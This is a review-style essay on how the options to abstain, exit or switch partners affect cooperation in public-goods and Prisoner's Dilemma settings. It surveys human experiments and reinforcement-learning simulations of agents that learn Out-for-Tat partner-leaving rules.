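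The biggest weakness of a minimum is that the members may want to waive it. If one agent refuses to join under a minimum of five, the other four get nothing by sticking to the rule and 1.4 each by going ahead without it. An agent that expects them to go ahead will stay out and get 2.4. The rule therefore needs something to stop the members from waiving it, such as a mediator that contributes on their behalf only if all five have delegated to it.

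Resentment of free-riders might have the same effect. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, show that self-interested players may set up an institution that can punish its members for not contributing, even when only some of the players join. In their experiment, however, people were unwilling to set up institutions that let others free-ride. Four agents who felt that way would give up 1.4 each rather than go ahead without the fifth, so the fifth would have to join.

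### Deciding more than once

Agents often decide over time whether to join. Battaglini and Palfrey observe that protests and treaties often start small, and that time helps participants coordinate to reach the numbers they need. In the five-agent example, time would help two agents form an agreement but would not bring in a third. If the agents decided one after another, publicly and irrevocably, the first three would refuse. The last two would join because otherwise neither would gain anything. The total gain would be 4, more than the 1.4 from independent decisions but far below 10.

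If the whole game is repeated, the members can threaten to stop contributing for good as soon as anyone leaves. An agent that leaves a full agreement gets 2.4 instead of 2 in that round and then loses 2 in every later round. The threat is therefore enough to deter leaving if the chance of another round is at least one in six.

Each of the four remaining members would lose 1.4 per round by carrying out the punishment, so all of them would do better to forgive the member that left. If they did, a second member could leave and get 1.8 instead of 1.4, and then a third could leave and get 1.2 instead of 0.8, leaving two members in the agreement. Barrett's repeated model rules out punishments that the countries would later agree to call off, so repetition helps much less there than in models where players can commit to punishing.

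### Benefits for members only

An agreement can also give its members a benefit that outsiders do not get. In the example, an agent that joins after two others contributes 1 and gets back only 0.6 of it, a loss of 0.4. A benefit worth more than 0.4 to each member would make joining the better choice whatever the others did. Providing it to all five members would use just over 2 of the total gain of 10, leaving nearly 8.

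The benefit makes joining more attractive only if it is worth more to members than they pay for it. A member who paid 0.4 to receive 0.4 would gain nothing. An outside sponsor could pay for the benefit, or the members could offer a service that costs less than it is worth to them.

A penalty of more than 0.4 on outsiders would also work. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, and considers trade restrictions as a way to do this. But restrictions strong enough to matter may not be credible or legitimate, so Barrett recommends separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

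Exclusion can also break down after the members have paid for the good. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) describes two families on an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family, and a low-quality one costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If they split the cost of the better cable, each gains 8.

Now suppose one family refuses to take part. Once the other has bought a cable, both gain if it sells access to the family that refused, and they split the value of that access equally. The buyer would end up with 4 from the better cable and 5 from the cheaper one, so it chooses the cheaper one. The family that refused gets 10, more than the 8 it would get by cooperating. The threat to exclude that family fails because the buyer would lose money by carrying it out.

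Ellingsen and Paltseva also model larger groups, in which members decide how much to spend on quality. Everyone would join if members could never sell access to outsiders. When they can sell it, the number who join depends on how much of the value of access outsiders keep when they negotiate a price. For five players and negligible fixed costs, the formulas imply that at least one player stays out once outsiders keep more than about 56 per cent. At 80 per cent, only two of the five join.

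The option to buy access later can also undo the remedy in the five-agent example. Suppose four members have contributed and each contribution brings 0.6 to everyone with access, so access is worth 2.4 to the outsider. If the outsider pays half of this and keeps the σ = 1 it earned in the meantime, it ends up with 1.2 + 1 = 2.2, more than the 2 it would have gained by joining at the start.

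## Experiments with people

The players in these models copy successful strategies or calculate their best move, but people do not reliably do either. Experiments can show what people do when they have the option to abstain or leave. If cooperation rises in such an experiment, people may be behaving differently because they or their partners can stay out, or they may be behaving as before while those who would have defected are no longer playing.

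Suppose 100 people have to play and 40 of them cooperate. When the researchers then allow them to abstain, 10 cooperators and 45 defectors drop out. Of the 45 people who still play, 30 cooperate, so the cooperation rate rises from 40 to 67 per cent although none of them has changed their behaviour. This selection can help the remaining cooperators because they meet one another more often, but there are fewer of them.

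To separate the two explanations, researchers need to know how those who opted out would have behaved. They can measure everyone's willingness to cooperate in a different game beforehand, have the same people play with and without the option to opt out, or record each person's move before anyone can withdraw. Comparing a group of volunteers with a separate group of people required to play is not enough to show this.

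### Who chooses to play

The best-known evidence for selection comes from Orbell and Dawes, who found that people who intended to cooperate were more willing to play than those who intended to defect. This difference raised total earnings, and the cooperators gained relative to the defectors.

*Trust, Social Categories, and Individuals* (Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea, 1994) describes two experiments. Six people, recruited through newspaper advertisements, sat around a room, and each played one Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other five. In one experiment they had to cooperate or defect. In the other they could also opt out, in which case neither player gained or lost anything from that game.

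Opting out only matters if playing can lead to a loss. The researchers could not take people's own money, so they paid each participant $20 for filling in a long questionnaire and had them put the cash on a table in the middle of the room. Participants would double the money if they exploited all five partners and lose it if all five exploited them. They also estimated how likely each partner was to cooperate.

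Cooperators need more confidence in their partners than defectors do before playing is worthwhile. In an example from the paper, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets −4. A player who doesn't play gets 0. With these payoffs, a person set on cooperating should play only if the partner's chance of cooperating is above 67 per cent, whereas a person set on defecting should play if it is above 14 per cent.

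Orbell and Dawes attribute the cooperators' willingness to play to the false consensus effect, people's habit of predicting others' behaviour from their own. The effect is real, but it may be too weak to explain this willingness by itself. In *Entry or Exit?*, the working paper behind their study of voluntary participation, Nosenzo and Tufano (2015) asked 382 people to guess how many others in the room would cooperate. Cooperators guessed 48 per cent on average and free-riders 31 per cent. With those beliefs, a typical cooperator should refuse to play the game in the example and a typical free-rider should accept. Either the bias was stronger in Orbell and Dawes's experiments, or people relied on a general impression of their partner without working out what they could lose.

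A similar prediction proved wrong in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?*, which examines people who can leave a group altogether. If everyone tries to earn as much as possible, cooperators should leave at a higher rate than defectors. In the experiment, they did not leave more often.

People also seem poor at recognising who will cooperate. Orbell and colleagues found that participants expected women in general to cooperate more than men, but did not use gender to predict what a particular partner would do or to decide whether to play. In fact, women and men cooperated equally often. In another experiment, reported in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, participants were more likely to reject partners who intended to cooperate than partners who intended to defect, which surprised the researchers. Letting people choose their partners could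 therefore help defectors if they are better at making a good impression.

The main weakness of the opt-out design is that it does not record what people who opt out would otherwise have done. The form in the 1994 paper, for example, had one box each for cooperating, defecting and opting out. Researchers have to infer the missing choice from the person's other games or from people who could not opt out.

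### The cycle in the laboratory

*Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game* (Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski, 2003) tested whether the cycle predicted by Hauert and colleagues' model occurs among people. Participants played anonymously, so nobody could punish defectors or build a reputation. The cycle appeared, and cooperation continued at a substantial level on average.

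The researchers also manipulated the display of other people's decisions. When it falsely showed that defection was the most common choice, people soon chose to abstain most often. Cooperation then became the most common choice, followed by defection.

These manipulated runs are good evidence that participants' beliefs about the others affected their behaviour. The researchers changed these beliefs without changing who was in the room, and the participants responded in the direction the model predicts. The runs don't show whether they did so for the same reason as players in the model, who copy those who earned more. The participants may instead have worked out the best reply to what they saw. Because the displays were false, the runs also can't show how often a group would get into each situation by itself.

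The option to abstain may also have only a modest benefit. According to Nosenzo and Tufano, My and Chalvignac (2010) compared a standard repeated public goods game with one that people could sit out, and found that the option had a weak positive effect on contributions.

### Abstaining before or after seeing the other's move

In Nosenzo and Tufano's experiment, students at the University of Nottingham played a public goods game once, in pairs. Each had 20 tokens, worth 3 points if kept and 2 points to each of the two players if contributed. A player's payoff is therefore

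$$60 - (\text{own contribution}) + 2 \times (\text{partner's contribution})$$

If both contribute everything, each gets 80 points, and if neither contributes, each gets 60.

In two of the versions, players chose before the game whether to take part or accept a fixed payoff. In another, they could withdraw after contributing and seeing their partner's contribution. This option, which Nosenzo and Tufano call "exit", is a late form of abstaining, because either player's withdrawal gives both the fixed payoff and nobody gets a new partner.

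| Version | Fixed payoff | People | People who made a contribution decision | Average contribution | Contributed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | – | 68 | 68 | 22% | 43% |
| Abstain before the game | 61 | 92 | 68 | 22% | 50% |
| Abstain before the game | 70 | 154 | 38 | 22% | 53% |
| Withdraw afterwards | 61 | 68 | 68 | 47% | 25% |

The option to abstain beforehand made no difference to the average contribution. When abstaining earned a fixed payoff of 61, this could have been because only 14 per cent of participants abstained. But when the researchers raised the payoff to 70, half of the participants abstained, and those who played still contributed 22 per cent.

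Selection failed because cooperators were no more likely than free-riders to enter the public goods game. Everyone had first played a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other responds, and participants who would answer cooperation with cooperation counted as cooperators. The measure was meaningful, since these people later contributed more than the free-riders. The only characteristic that clearly predicted entry was how willing people said they were to take risks.

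The option to withdraw afterwards more than doubled contributions. All 68 people contributed before anybody could leave, so the increase must have come from a change in their behaviour, not from selection.

The option to withdraw may have encouraged people to contribute both by making free-riding less profitable and by making contributing safer. Without the option, a person who contributes everything to a partner who contributes nothing gets 40 points, and the partner gets 100. With it, the contributor can withdraw, and both get 61. Nosenzo and Tufano think the threat to free-riders mattered more, because people withdrew in 80 per cent of cases where their partner had contributed less than they had, and in only 10 per cent of other cases. But people decided whether to withdraw after seeing the contributions, so those decisions may not show why they contributed in the first place. An experiment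 that automatically refunded exploited contributors without changing the free-rider's payoff would help to separate the two reasons.

At least one person withdrew in 26 of the 34 pairs, and these withdrawals wiped out nearly all the gain from higher contributions. The average across all pairs was 64.6 points, practically the same as the 64.5 in the compulsory game. If nobody had withdrawn, the higher contributions would have raised it to about 69.4. The eight pairs in which nobody withdrew earned an average of 76.4 points each. The students played only once. In a repeated game, people might have learned to match their partner's contribution and withdrawn less often.

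The experiment doesn't contradict Hauert and colleagues' model of shrinking groups, which requires groups of more than two players and an r above 2. Participants played only in pairs, and contributing a token raised its value to the pair from 3 points to 4, so r was about 1.3.

Selection can work better if people must make a sacrifice to join a group. Aimone and colleagues (2013), cited by Nosenzo and Tufano, grouped people by how much of the return on their private investments they were willing to give up. Cooperators were willing to give up more than free-riders, so they ended up together and contributed more. The sacrifice itself is wasteful, but it seems to deter free-riders, which a free choice between playing and abstaining did not do.

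In most other experiments, people play repeatedly and decide whether to continue after seeing earlier results. Hauk (2003), for example, found that an outside option increased cooperation in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Nosenzo and Tufano point out that such designs do not separate the two explanations, because a person who stays out of the next round may be punishing a partner, avoiding a bad group or both.

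### Leaving for a new partner

In the experiments so far, people who stayed out received a fixed payoff. In *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2016) instead let people leave one partner for another. The participants, 264 students at Beijing Normal University, played at least 65 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs were 5, 4, 2 and 1, so cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the partner's by 3.

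Some participants stayed with their partner until the computer split the pair, which had a one-in-six chance of happening after each round. Others had the same chance of being split up but could also leave after any round, and a third group got a new partner every round. The payoffs in the last column follow from the overall rates of cooperation.

| Rule | Cooperation, first 60 rounds | First 10 rounds | Rounds 51 to 60 | Average payoff per round |
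|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners cannot leave | 72% | 64% | 80% | 3.4 |
| Partners can leave | 56% | 56% | 58% | 3.1 |
| New partner every round | 32% | 39% | 28% | 2.6 |

The option to leave reduced cooperation compared with pairs that had to stay together, but it was still much higher than among strangers. Differences in who played cannot explain these results, because everybody kept playing and every move counted, although the option did change who played with whom.

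Most participants used something like Out-for-Tat. About 85 per cent were significantly more likely to leave a partner who had defected than one who had cooperated. But participants were much more patient than the players in the models. When one player cooperated and the other defected, the cooperator left in only a third of cases. Many stayed and defected in retaliation, and some went on cooperating, perhaps to encourage the other player to cooperate.

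This patience may explain why there was less cooperation than the researchers' model predicted. In the model, everybody leaves a defector at once, and the stable share of cooperators is 82 per cent. The participants gave defectors more time to exploit them.

Defectors also violated the models' assumptions. They left a cooperative partner 35 per cent of the time, although a player maximising their earnings would stay until the partner retaliated. They may have expected retaliation and left before it came, like the hit-and-run players in the repeated-game models.

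People who could leave cooperated less, whereas the option to leave never reduced cooperation in the simulations by Graser and colleagues. These results may be compatible, because part of the gain in the simulations came from escaping general defection faster. The students in fixed pairs cooperated 64 per cent of the time from the beginning, so they had no general defection to escape. To test this benefit, an experiment would have to start with a population that had already stopped cooperating, or run for much longer.

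Zhang and colleagues ran the version with leaving in three separate groups, but ran each of the other two versions in only one. People in the same group influence one another, so one unusually cooperative group could account for part of the difference. The ordering of the three versions is plausible, but I would not rely on the exact gaps between them.

The option to leave can have the opposite effect if leaving doesn't lead to a new partner. Wilson and Wu, whose experiment Nosenzo and Tufano summarise, let either player end a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for good and take a fixed payoff instead. This option could substantially increase cooperation. Unlike in the Beijing experiment, where a new partner was always readily available, a defector could not go on to exploit somebody else.

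### Choosing a group with sanctions

People can also choose which rules they play under. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006), in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions*, let participants choose repeatedly between two groups that played a public goods game. Only members of one group could punish and reward each other after seeing the contributions. Most people avoided that group at first, but over time practically everyone moved to it and contributed heavily. Researchers have since given language models the same choice.

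Selection could explain high contributions in the early rounds, when only a minority had chosen the group with sanctions, but not at the end, when the group contained almost everybody, including people who had started out as free-riders elsewhere. At least some of these free-riders must have changed their behaviour. The design does not separate the effects of punishment, reward and seeing others contribute.

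The participants also could not opt out of both groups. Anyone who disliked sanctions could only join the group without them, where people contributed less and less, so they gave up very little by moving to the group with sanctions. Some might have stayed out of both groups if doing so had paid well.

Outsiders in that experiment got nothing from the other group's contributions. When outsiders do benefit, people may refuse to go ahead, as in the experiment by Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl.

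Cason and colleagues (2002, 2004) found a harsher version of this reaction in experiments that Nosenzo and Tufano also describe. People could announce that they would not help provide a public good and still benefit from what others provided. Some who took part contributed less than was best for themselves in order to hurt those who had opted out. Over time, there was less free-riding than the standard theory predicts.

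This is a change in behaviour that brings a loss. Whether software agents would accept such a loss presumably depends on how their developers build and instruct them.

### Whether loners punish cooperators

Rand and Nowak also tested whether real loners punish cooperators, as loners in their model do. They ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments. Groups of four played a public goods game with r = 2. Each person had 40 cents to contribute or keep, or could instead abstain and receive 50 cents. The participants then played a compulsory game with new partners, without first learning the result of the optional game.

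In the first experiment, 73 people played both the optional and the compulsory game. Those who had abstained in the optional game contributed significantly less when they had to play. In the second experiment, 196 people could punish one another after the compulsory game, paying 4 cents to take away 12 cents or 8 cents to take away 24. Those who had abstained earlier spent significantly more on punishing people who contributed everything.

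Both findings fit the model, but Rand and Nowak call the evidence preliminary. The stakes were small, with participants earning about a dollar or less from their decisions. In the model, loners punish while abstaining. No one did so in the experiment, which recorded only how people who preferred to abstain behaved once they had to play.

Pancotto, Righi and Takács (2023), in *Voluntary play increases cooperation in the presence of punishment*, repeated the design with 236 people from several Italian towns, most of whom were not students. The researchers brought tablets and mobile cubicles to council chambers and other local venues, and participants earned about 20 euros. This time, abstainers could punish and be punished.

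In the experiment, however, the people who punished high contributors were mainly those who had taken part but contributed little. Abstainers spent little on punishing anybody and hardly ever punished one another. Pancotto and colleagues conclude that abstainers simply want to avoid interaction, as García and Traulsen had suggested.

I doubt the two experiments contradict each other as sharply as this suggests, because they gave people different reasons to abstain. In Rand and Nowak's game, a player who abstained got 50 cents, while a free-rider kept 40 cents and got a share of the pool. If all three others played, free-riding paid more than abstaining only if they contributed more than about 7 cents each on average, so a selfish person who expected less than that would abstain. In the Italian game, abstaining paid 40 tokens, the same as free-riding when nobody contributed, so without punishment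 a selfish person had no reason to abstain.

Only 12 of the 176 people who could abstain but not punish chose to abstain. The selfish pessimists whom Rand and Nowak counted as loners would mostly have played in Italy and contributed little. They may have been among the low contributors who punished high contributors there. Offering the same people different payoffs for abstaining would test this explanation.

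Too few people also abstained to settle the question, only 38 of the 236 when punishment was possible. The closest comparison with Rand and Nowak's result is how these 38 people punished when they had to play, but the estimate is very imprecise. Their odds of punishing a full contributor could have been anywhere from about a quarter to more than twice those of other people.

The Italian experiment is more informative about selection, because the same people played with and without the option to abstain. Despite the paper's title, contributions were highest when participation was compulsory and punishment was possible. The last column counts abstainers as contributing nothing:

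| Game | Average contribution of those who played, out of 40 | Average contribution of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Optional, no punishment | 25.9 | 24.1 |
| Compulsory, no punishment | 25.3 | 25.3 |
| Optional, with punishment | 26.4 | 22.2 |
| Compulsory, with punishment | 27.6 | 27.6 |

In the two games with punishment, the average contribution among those who played was only 1.2 tokens lower when people could abstain, because two effects partly offset each other. The people who had chosen to play the optional game contributed 26.4 tokens in it and 28.3 in the compulsory game. Those who had abstained contributed 23.9 when they had to play, which lowered the compulsory game's average to 27.6. The option to abstain therefore raised the average contribution by about 0.7 tokens by keeping low contributors out, and lowered it by about 1.9 because the others gave less.

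Pancotto and colleagues suggest that people trusted punishment more when nobody could avoid the game, but there may be a simpler explanation. Everybody played the games in the same order. The compulsory game with punishment came last, just after participants had seen what others contributed in the optional game. Practice or this information might have raised contributions even if the rules had stayed the same. Having half of the participants play the two games in reverse order would have tested this.

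The people who contributed most in the optional game spent about as much on punishing abstainers as on punishing players who gave little, even though abstainers got no share of the pool. In the reputation model by Podder and colleagues, cooperation rose most when players judged defectors more harshly than abstainers. The highest contributors in this experiment did not make that distinction on their own.

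## Simulations of reinforcement-learning agents that can change partners

Simulations of reinforcement-learning agents can show whether agents discover rules like Out-for-Tat (stay with cooperators and leave defectors) without having them written into the model. Unlike people in an experiment, these agents usually start with no habits or expectations, and learn only from the moves they made and the rewards that followed.

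### Why independent learners defect

Many of these simulations use Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it will get if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here r is the reward the agent has just received and s′ is the situation it now faces. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes tries another.

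Suppose agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and get a random partner every round. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the partner does. The agent's move doesn't affect who its next partner is, so its estimate of future rewards is on average the same after either move. The agent therefore comes to estimate a higher total reward for defecting, and defects. Its partners also learn to defect, which makes everyone worse off. No agent can trace this loss to its own defections, because the others change their behaviour many rounds later and for many reasons.

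If agents can choose or leave partners, an agent's move affects who it plays with next. With these payoffs, cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 in the current round, and a partner who cooperates raises it by 3 more than one who defects. Over the current round and the next, cooperating therefore gives a higher total payoff if it raises the probability that the next partner cooperates by more than 1/3.

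### Choosing a partner and learning when to leave

In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) simulated agents that choose their partners. In every round, each agent sees every other agent's last move and picks one agent to play with. The chosen agent cannot refuse, so a popular agent may play many games in a round. Each agent uses Q-learning with two neural networks, one for choosing a partner and one for choosing a move.

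At first the agents chose partners badly and learned to defect. After about 2,500 episodes they had learned to pick partners who had just cooperated and exploit them. Being picked still helped the cooperators a little, since no payoff was below 0 and some of the extra games gave them 3. After about 5,000 episodes tit-for-tat began to spread, so defectors who picked a recent cooperator increasingly met defection. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome by episode 10,000 and accounted for a large majority of games after about 15,000. When the program paired agents at random instead, they soon learned to defect and never stopped.

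An agent that punished a defector by defecting was less likely to be picked in the next round, because its last move was a defection. While tit-for-tat was spreading, agents that always cooperated earned the most because, like the second-order free-riders in the models of punishment, they left the punishing to others.

No agent in that simulation could refuse a partner. Leung and Turrini gave their agents a weaker power, which is closer to how people and firms leave partnerships. Either partner can end the partnership after any round, and both then get a random new partner from the other free agents. Each agent sees its partner's last move, even if that move was against another agent, and uses Q-learning to decide whether to stay and whether to cooperate.

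The agents learned when to leave long before they learned to cooperate. In this set-up, an agent benefits from staying with a cooperator whether it plans to cooperate or defect, and loses nothing by leaving a defector. Out-for-Tat was the most common leaving rule by episode 20,000, and mutual cooperation overtook mutual defection only after that. Nearly 80 per cent of agents cooperated by episode 100,000, levelling off at about 85 per cent in longer runs. By then, agents that always defected made most of the decisions to leave.

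*To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, 2024) simulated 1,000 agents on a network, where each played with about 30 neighbours at once. The agents used Q-learning to learn when to cut a link, but they chose their moves by copying neighbours, favouring those with higher payoffs. After a cut, one of the two agents received a random new neighbour.

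Over 90 per cent of these agents soon learned Out-for-Tat, but cooperation spread to everyone only if agents revised their links often enough relative to their moves. Otherwise, cooperators copied neighbouring defectors before they could leave them. Where defection took over, some agents went back to keeping every link, since a new neighbour would probably defect too. Cooperation also spread more slowly when agents had more neighbours, because they had more defectors to leave.

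| Study | Agents | How they learn | What they see | Cooperation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues | 20 | Q-learning with neural networks | Everyone's last move | Large majority of games | Random pairs: defection |
| Leung and Turrini | 20 | Q-learning | Partner's last move | About 85% | Random pairs: defection. Out-for-Tat imposed: over 80%, reached sooner |
| Leung and colleagues | 1,000 | Q-learning for links, copying for moves | Neighbour's current move | Up to 100% if links change fast | Fixed network: defection in the hardest games. Out-for-Tat imposed: less relinking needed |

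Imposing Out-for-Tat did not always help. On the network, cooperation fell again when agents with the imposed rule revised their links very often. Pairs of defectors became cut off from everyone else. The model did not let an agent cut its last link, so these pairs stayed together and had nobody better to copy. In a follow-up, *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Fan, Leung and Turrini (2025) let agents on networks learn both their links and their moves.

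The control with random pairs may exaggerate the benefit of being able to leave. It shows that agents cooperate more if they can keep a good partner than if they get a stranger every round, but not that they cooperate more than agents who must stay together. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, agents who could leave cooperated less than agents who had to stay together. Anastassacos and colleagues report that two Q-learners with nobody else to play end up defecting, but such a pair also differs from a population in other ways. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin made the comparison directly for another kind of selfish learning. They found that brief encounters in a population can reverse what happens in stable pairs, and that selfish learners in large populations can reach the best possible payoffs if they have some flexibility in choosing partners.

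### When leaving defectors makes cooperation pay

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, derived a condition under which cooperation grows. Their agents learn by policy gradient, a method that directly adjusts the probability of each action and raises it for actions that high rewards followed. Each agent has a single number, its probability x of cooperating, which it uses in every round whatever its partner has done. Cooperating gives the partner b, and defecting gives the agent itself c, where b is larger than c. The row player's payoffs are:

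| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | b | 0 |
| **Defect** | b + c | c |

With b = 3 and c = 1, these are the payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 used above. An agent plays an episode of H rounds and then adjusts x. On average, x changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2\alpha x^2(1-x)^2\,\Delta G$$

where ΔG is the difference in expected reward between cooperating and defecting, counting the current round and all later ones, and added up over the rounds of the episode. Everything else in the formula is positive, so agents learn to cooperate more if ΔG is above zero and less if it is below.

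Cooperating always costs c in the current round. Whether it brings anything later depends on the rule that decides when partners stay together:

| Rule | Partners stay together if | Effect of cooperating on the next partner's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat | both cooperated | Raises it |
| Reverse Out-for-Tat | both defected | Raises it |
| Always stay | always | None |
| Always switch | never | None |

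Under the last two rules, ΔG is −Hc and the whole population ends up defecting, regardless of how cooperative the agents were at the start.

To see what Out-for-Tat changes, take an episode of two rounds. Let ρ(y) be the share of agents that cooperate with probability y, and let μ be the average probability. An agent that defects in the first round always gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner also cooperated. Its second-round partner therefore comes from the distribution

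$$\rho_1(y) = y\,\rho(y) + (1-\mu)\,\rho(y)$$

The first term covers partners who cooperated and stayed, and the second covers replacements for those who defected. Cooperative partners are more likely to stay, so they are more common in the second round than in the population. Averaging y over this distribution gives μ + Var, where Var, the variance of y, measures how much agents differ in how often they cooperate.

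Cooperating in the first round thus raises the chance that the next partner cooperates by exactly Var, which is worth b × Var. The agent has only one probability for both rounds, so becoming more cooperative costs it c in each of them. Cooperation grows if

$$b \cdot \mathrm{Var} > 2c$$

Suppose half the agents cooperate 10 per cent of the time and half cooperate 90 per cent of the time. The average is 50 per cent, and every agent is 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.4², or 0.16. An agent that cooperates in the first round has an even chance of keeping its partner. A partner it keeps is nine times as likely to come from the more cooperative half as from the other, and will cooperate again with a probability of 82 per cent. A replacement cooperates with a probability of 50 per cent. On average, then, the agent's next partner cooperates with a probability of 66 per cent, compared with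 50 per cent if the agent had defected. This difference of 16 points, which equals the variance, has to make up for a cost of 2c, so b must exceed 12.5c.

The variance of a probability is at most 0.25, which occurs only when half the agents always cooperate and half never do. In a two-round episode, b must therefore always exceed 8c. Russell and colleagues state a limit of 4c, which follows from their condition but is too low to be sufficient. It would be correct if agents incurred c only in the first round.

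Longer episodes relax the condition. Cooperating costs c in every round, but it can improve the next partner in every round except the last, which is half of a two-round episode and only a twentieth of a twenty-round one. From a lower bound in the paper's proofs, cooperation grows for every agent if b × Var exceeds cH/(H − 1):

| Rounds per episode | Sufficient b if half cooperate 10% and half 90% | Sufficient b at the highest possible variance |
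|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5c | 8c |
| 3 | 9.4c | 6c |
| 5 | 7.8c | 5c |
| 20 | 6.6c | 4.2c |

The bound leaves out the benefit of keeping a good partner for more than one further round. Agents that already cooperate benefit most, because they are less likely to lose the partner by defecting. In the three-round version of the example, the formulas give a threshold of about 6.5c for the agents that cooperate 90 per cent of the time and 8.9c for the others. If b is 8c, the cooperative half learns to cooperate more and the other half learns to cooperate less.

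The option to change partners cannot start cooperation in a population where everyone behaves alike. If all agents cooperate with the same probability, a partner who has just cooperated is no more likely to cooperate next time than a stranger, so an agent has no reason to try to keep that partner. Cooperation therefore declines even if all the agents start out cooperating 90 per cent of the time. For the same reason, average behaviour never reaches full cooperation in the two-round model. As agents become more cooperative they also become more alike, and cooperation stops increasing once the variance has fallen to 2c/b.

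Chance can create the variation among agents that was missing at the start. Identical agents come to behave differently because they meet different partners and get different results by luck, and they diverge faster when the learning rate is higher. In simulations that started with every agent cooperating exactly half the time, raising the learning rate was enough to produce a group of cooperators. The paper's main simulation, with 1,000 agents, two-round episodes and b = 30c, also depended on this chance variation. Cooperation emerged under both Out-for-Tat and its reverse, although the initial variance was 0.05, below the 0.067 that the condition requires. The population split into a group that cooperated and a group that defected.

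The reverse rule succeeds even though it keeps pairs of defectors together and breaks up pairs of cooperators. It makes defecting less attractive by the same amount as Out-for-Tat makes cooperating more attractive. In the example, an agent that defects in the first round has an even chance of staying with a partner who also defected and who will cooperate only 18 per cent of the time. Its next partner cooperates with an average probability of 34 per cent, which is 16 points lower than if it had cooperated and drawn a new partner (50 per cent).

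Over two rounds, agents therefore learn the same thing under both rules, though an agent with a given x earns less under the reverse rule because its partners are worse. In longer episodes the rules differ in which agents they influence most, with the reverse rule most affecting agents that mostly defect, since they stay stuck with the same partner. Keeping defectors together helped cooperation in Křivan and Cressman's model because it removed them from the pool of players looking for a partner, but Russell and colleagues draw every new partner from the whole population. Their model therefore leaves out the risk of meeting other agents' rejected partners, which was the main deterrent in the model by Izquierdo and colleagues.

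The condition is also much stricter than the earlier simulations suggest. Anastassacos and colleagues used b = 3c, which is too low to meet the condition in any two-round population, yet most of their agents learned to cooperate. Those agents could retaliate against a partner with a bad record, and a good record brought them extra games. The agents of Russell and colleagues cannot retaliate and gain no extra games from a good record, which is also why they always defect when partners have to stay together. The condition is best read as a measure of what leaving achieves by itself.

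### What agents know about a new partner

In the simulations by Anastassacos and colleagues and by Leung and Turrini, each agent's last move is in effect public. If an agent cheats one partner and moves to another, the new partner can see this and respond. *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability* (Leung, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) removed this public record from the version in which agents choose their partners. Each of the 30 agents remembered only how the others had last treated it.

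Mutual cooperation then occurred in fewer than 20 per cent of games. It rose above 40 per cent when agents also updated their choice of partners after games that another agent had started, but the most common outcome was still one agent exploiting another. Agents with so little information kept returning to partners they knew, choosing only 1.5 different partners per episode on average, and did badly when one of those partners changed its behaviour.

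A small amount of outside information was enough to restore cooperation. When one randomly chosen agent watched each game and remembered both moves, mutual cooperation rose above 90 per cent, and agents chose 4.3 different partners on average. With 50 agents, mutual cooperation was about 85 per cent, and a second observer brought it back above 90 per cent. In a separate test, giving agents access to everybody's last move 30 per cent of the time was enough for about 85 per cent cooperation. A marketplace might therefore need to publish only a fraction of its agents' dealings, if the published information is accurate.

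Agents can cooperate less when they know who their partners are. In a simulation with 32 agents, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, showed some populations their partner's identity as well as its last move. Mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent, far lower than when identities were hidden. Agents that knew their partners could exploit unconditional cooperators and avoid those that retaliated. Anastassacos and colleagues had noticed that their defectors could not tell an unconditional cooperator from a tit-for-tat player that had just cooperated, which protected the unconditional cooperators.

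When agents could see a partner's last five or ten moves as well as its identity, mutual cooperation recovered to over 50 per cent. The results were no longer clearly different from those without identities, but 20 runs of each version may have been too few to detect a moderate difference. Cooperation seems to be lowest when records identify agents but contain little about their conduct.

*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) simulated 20 Q-learning agents that could leave their partners but knew nothing about a new partner's past. The agents could behave differently in the first round of a partnership than in later rounds. They learned to defect in the first round and to stay whatever their partner did in it. From the second round on, most of them either cooperated unconditionally or played tit-for-tat, and mutual cooperation became the most common outcome. When the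 agents were paired at random instead, they learned to defect.

This is the trust-building phase from the models of repeated games, and the agents found it without being instructed to. As in those models, one round of it is a weak deterrent by itself. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that waits one round, then defects and leaves would average 3 per round if every partner cooperated from the second round on, the same as with permanent cooperation. But a tit-for-tat player defects in the second round if it saw a defection in the first. If half of the partners do this, the average falls to 2.

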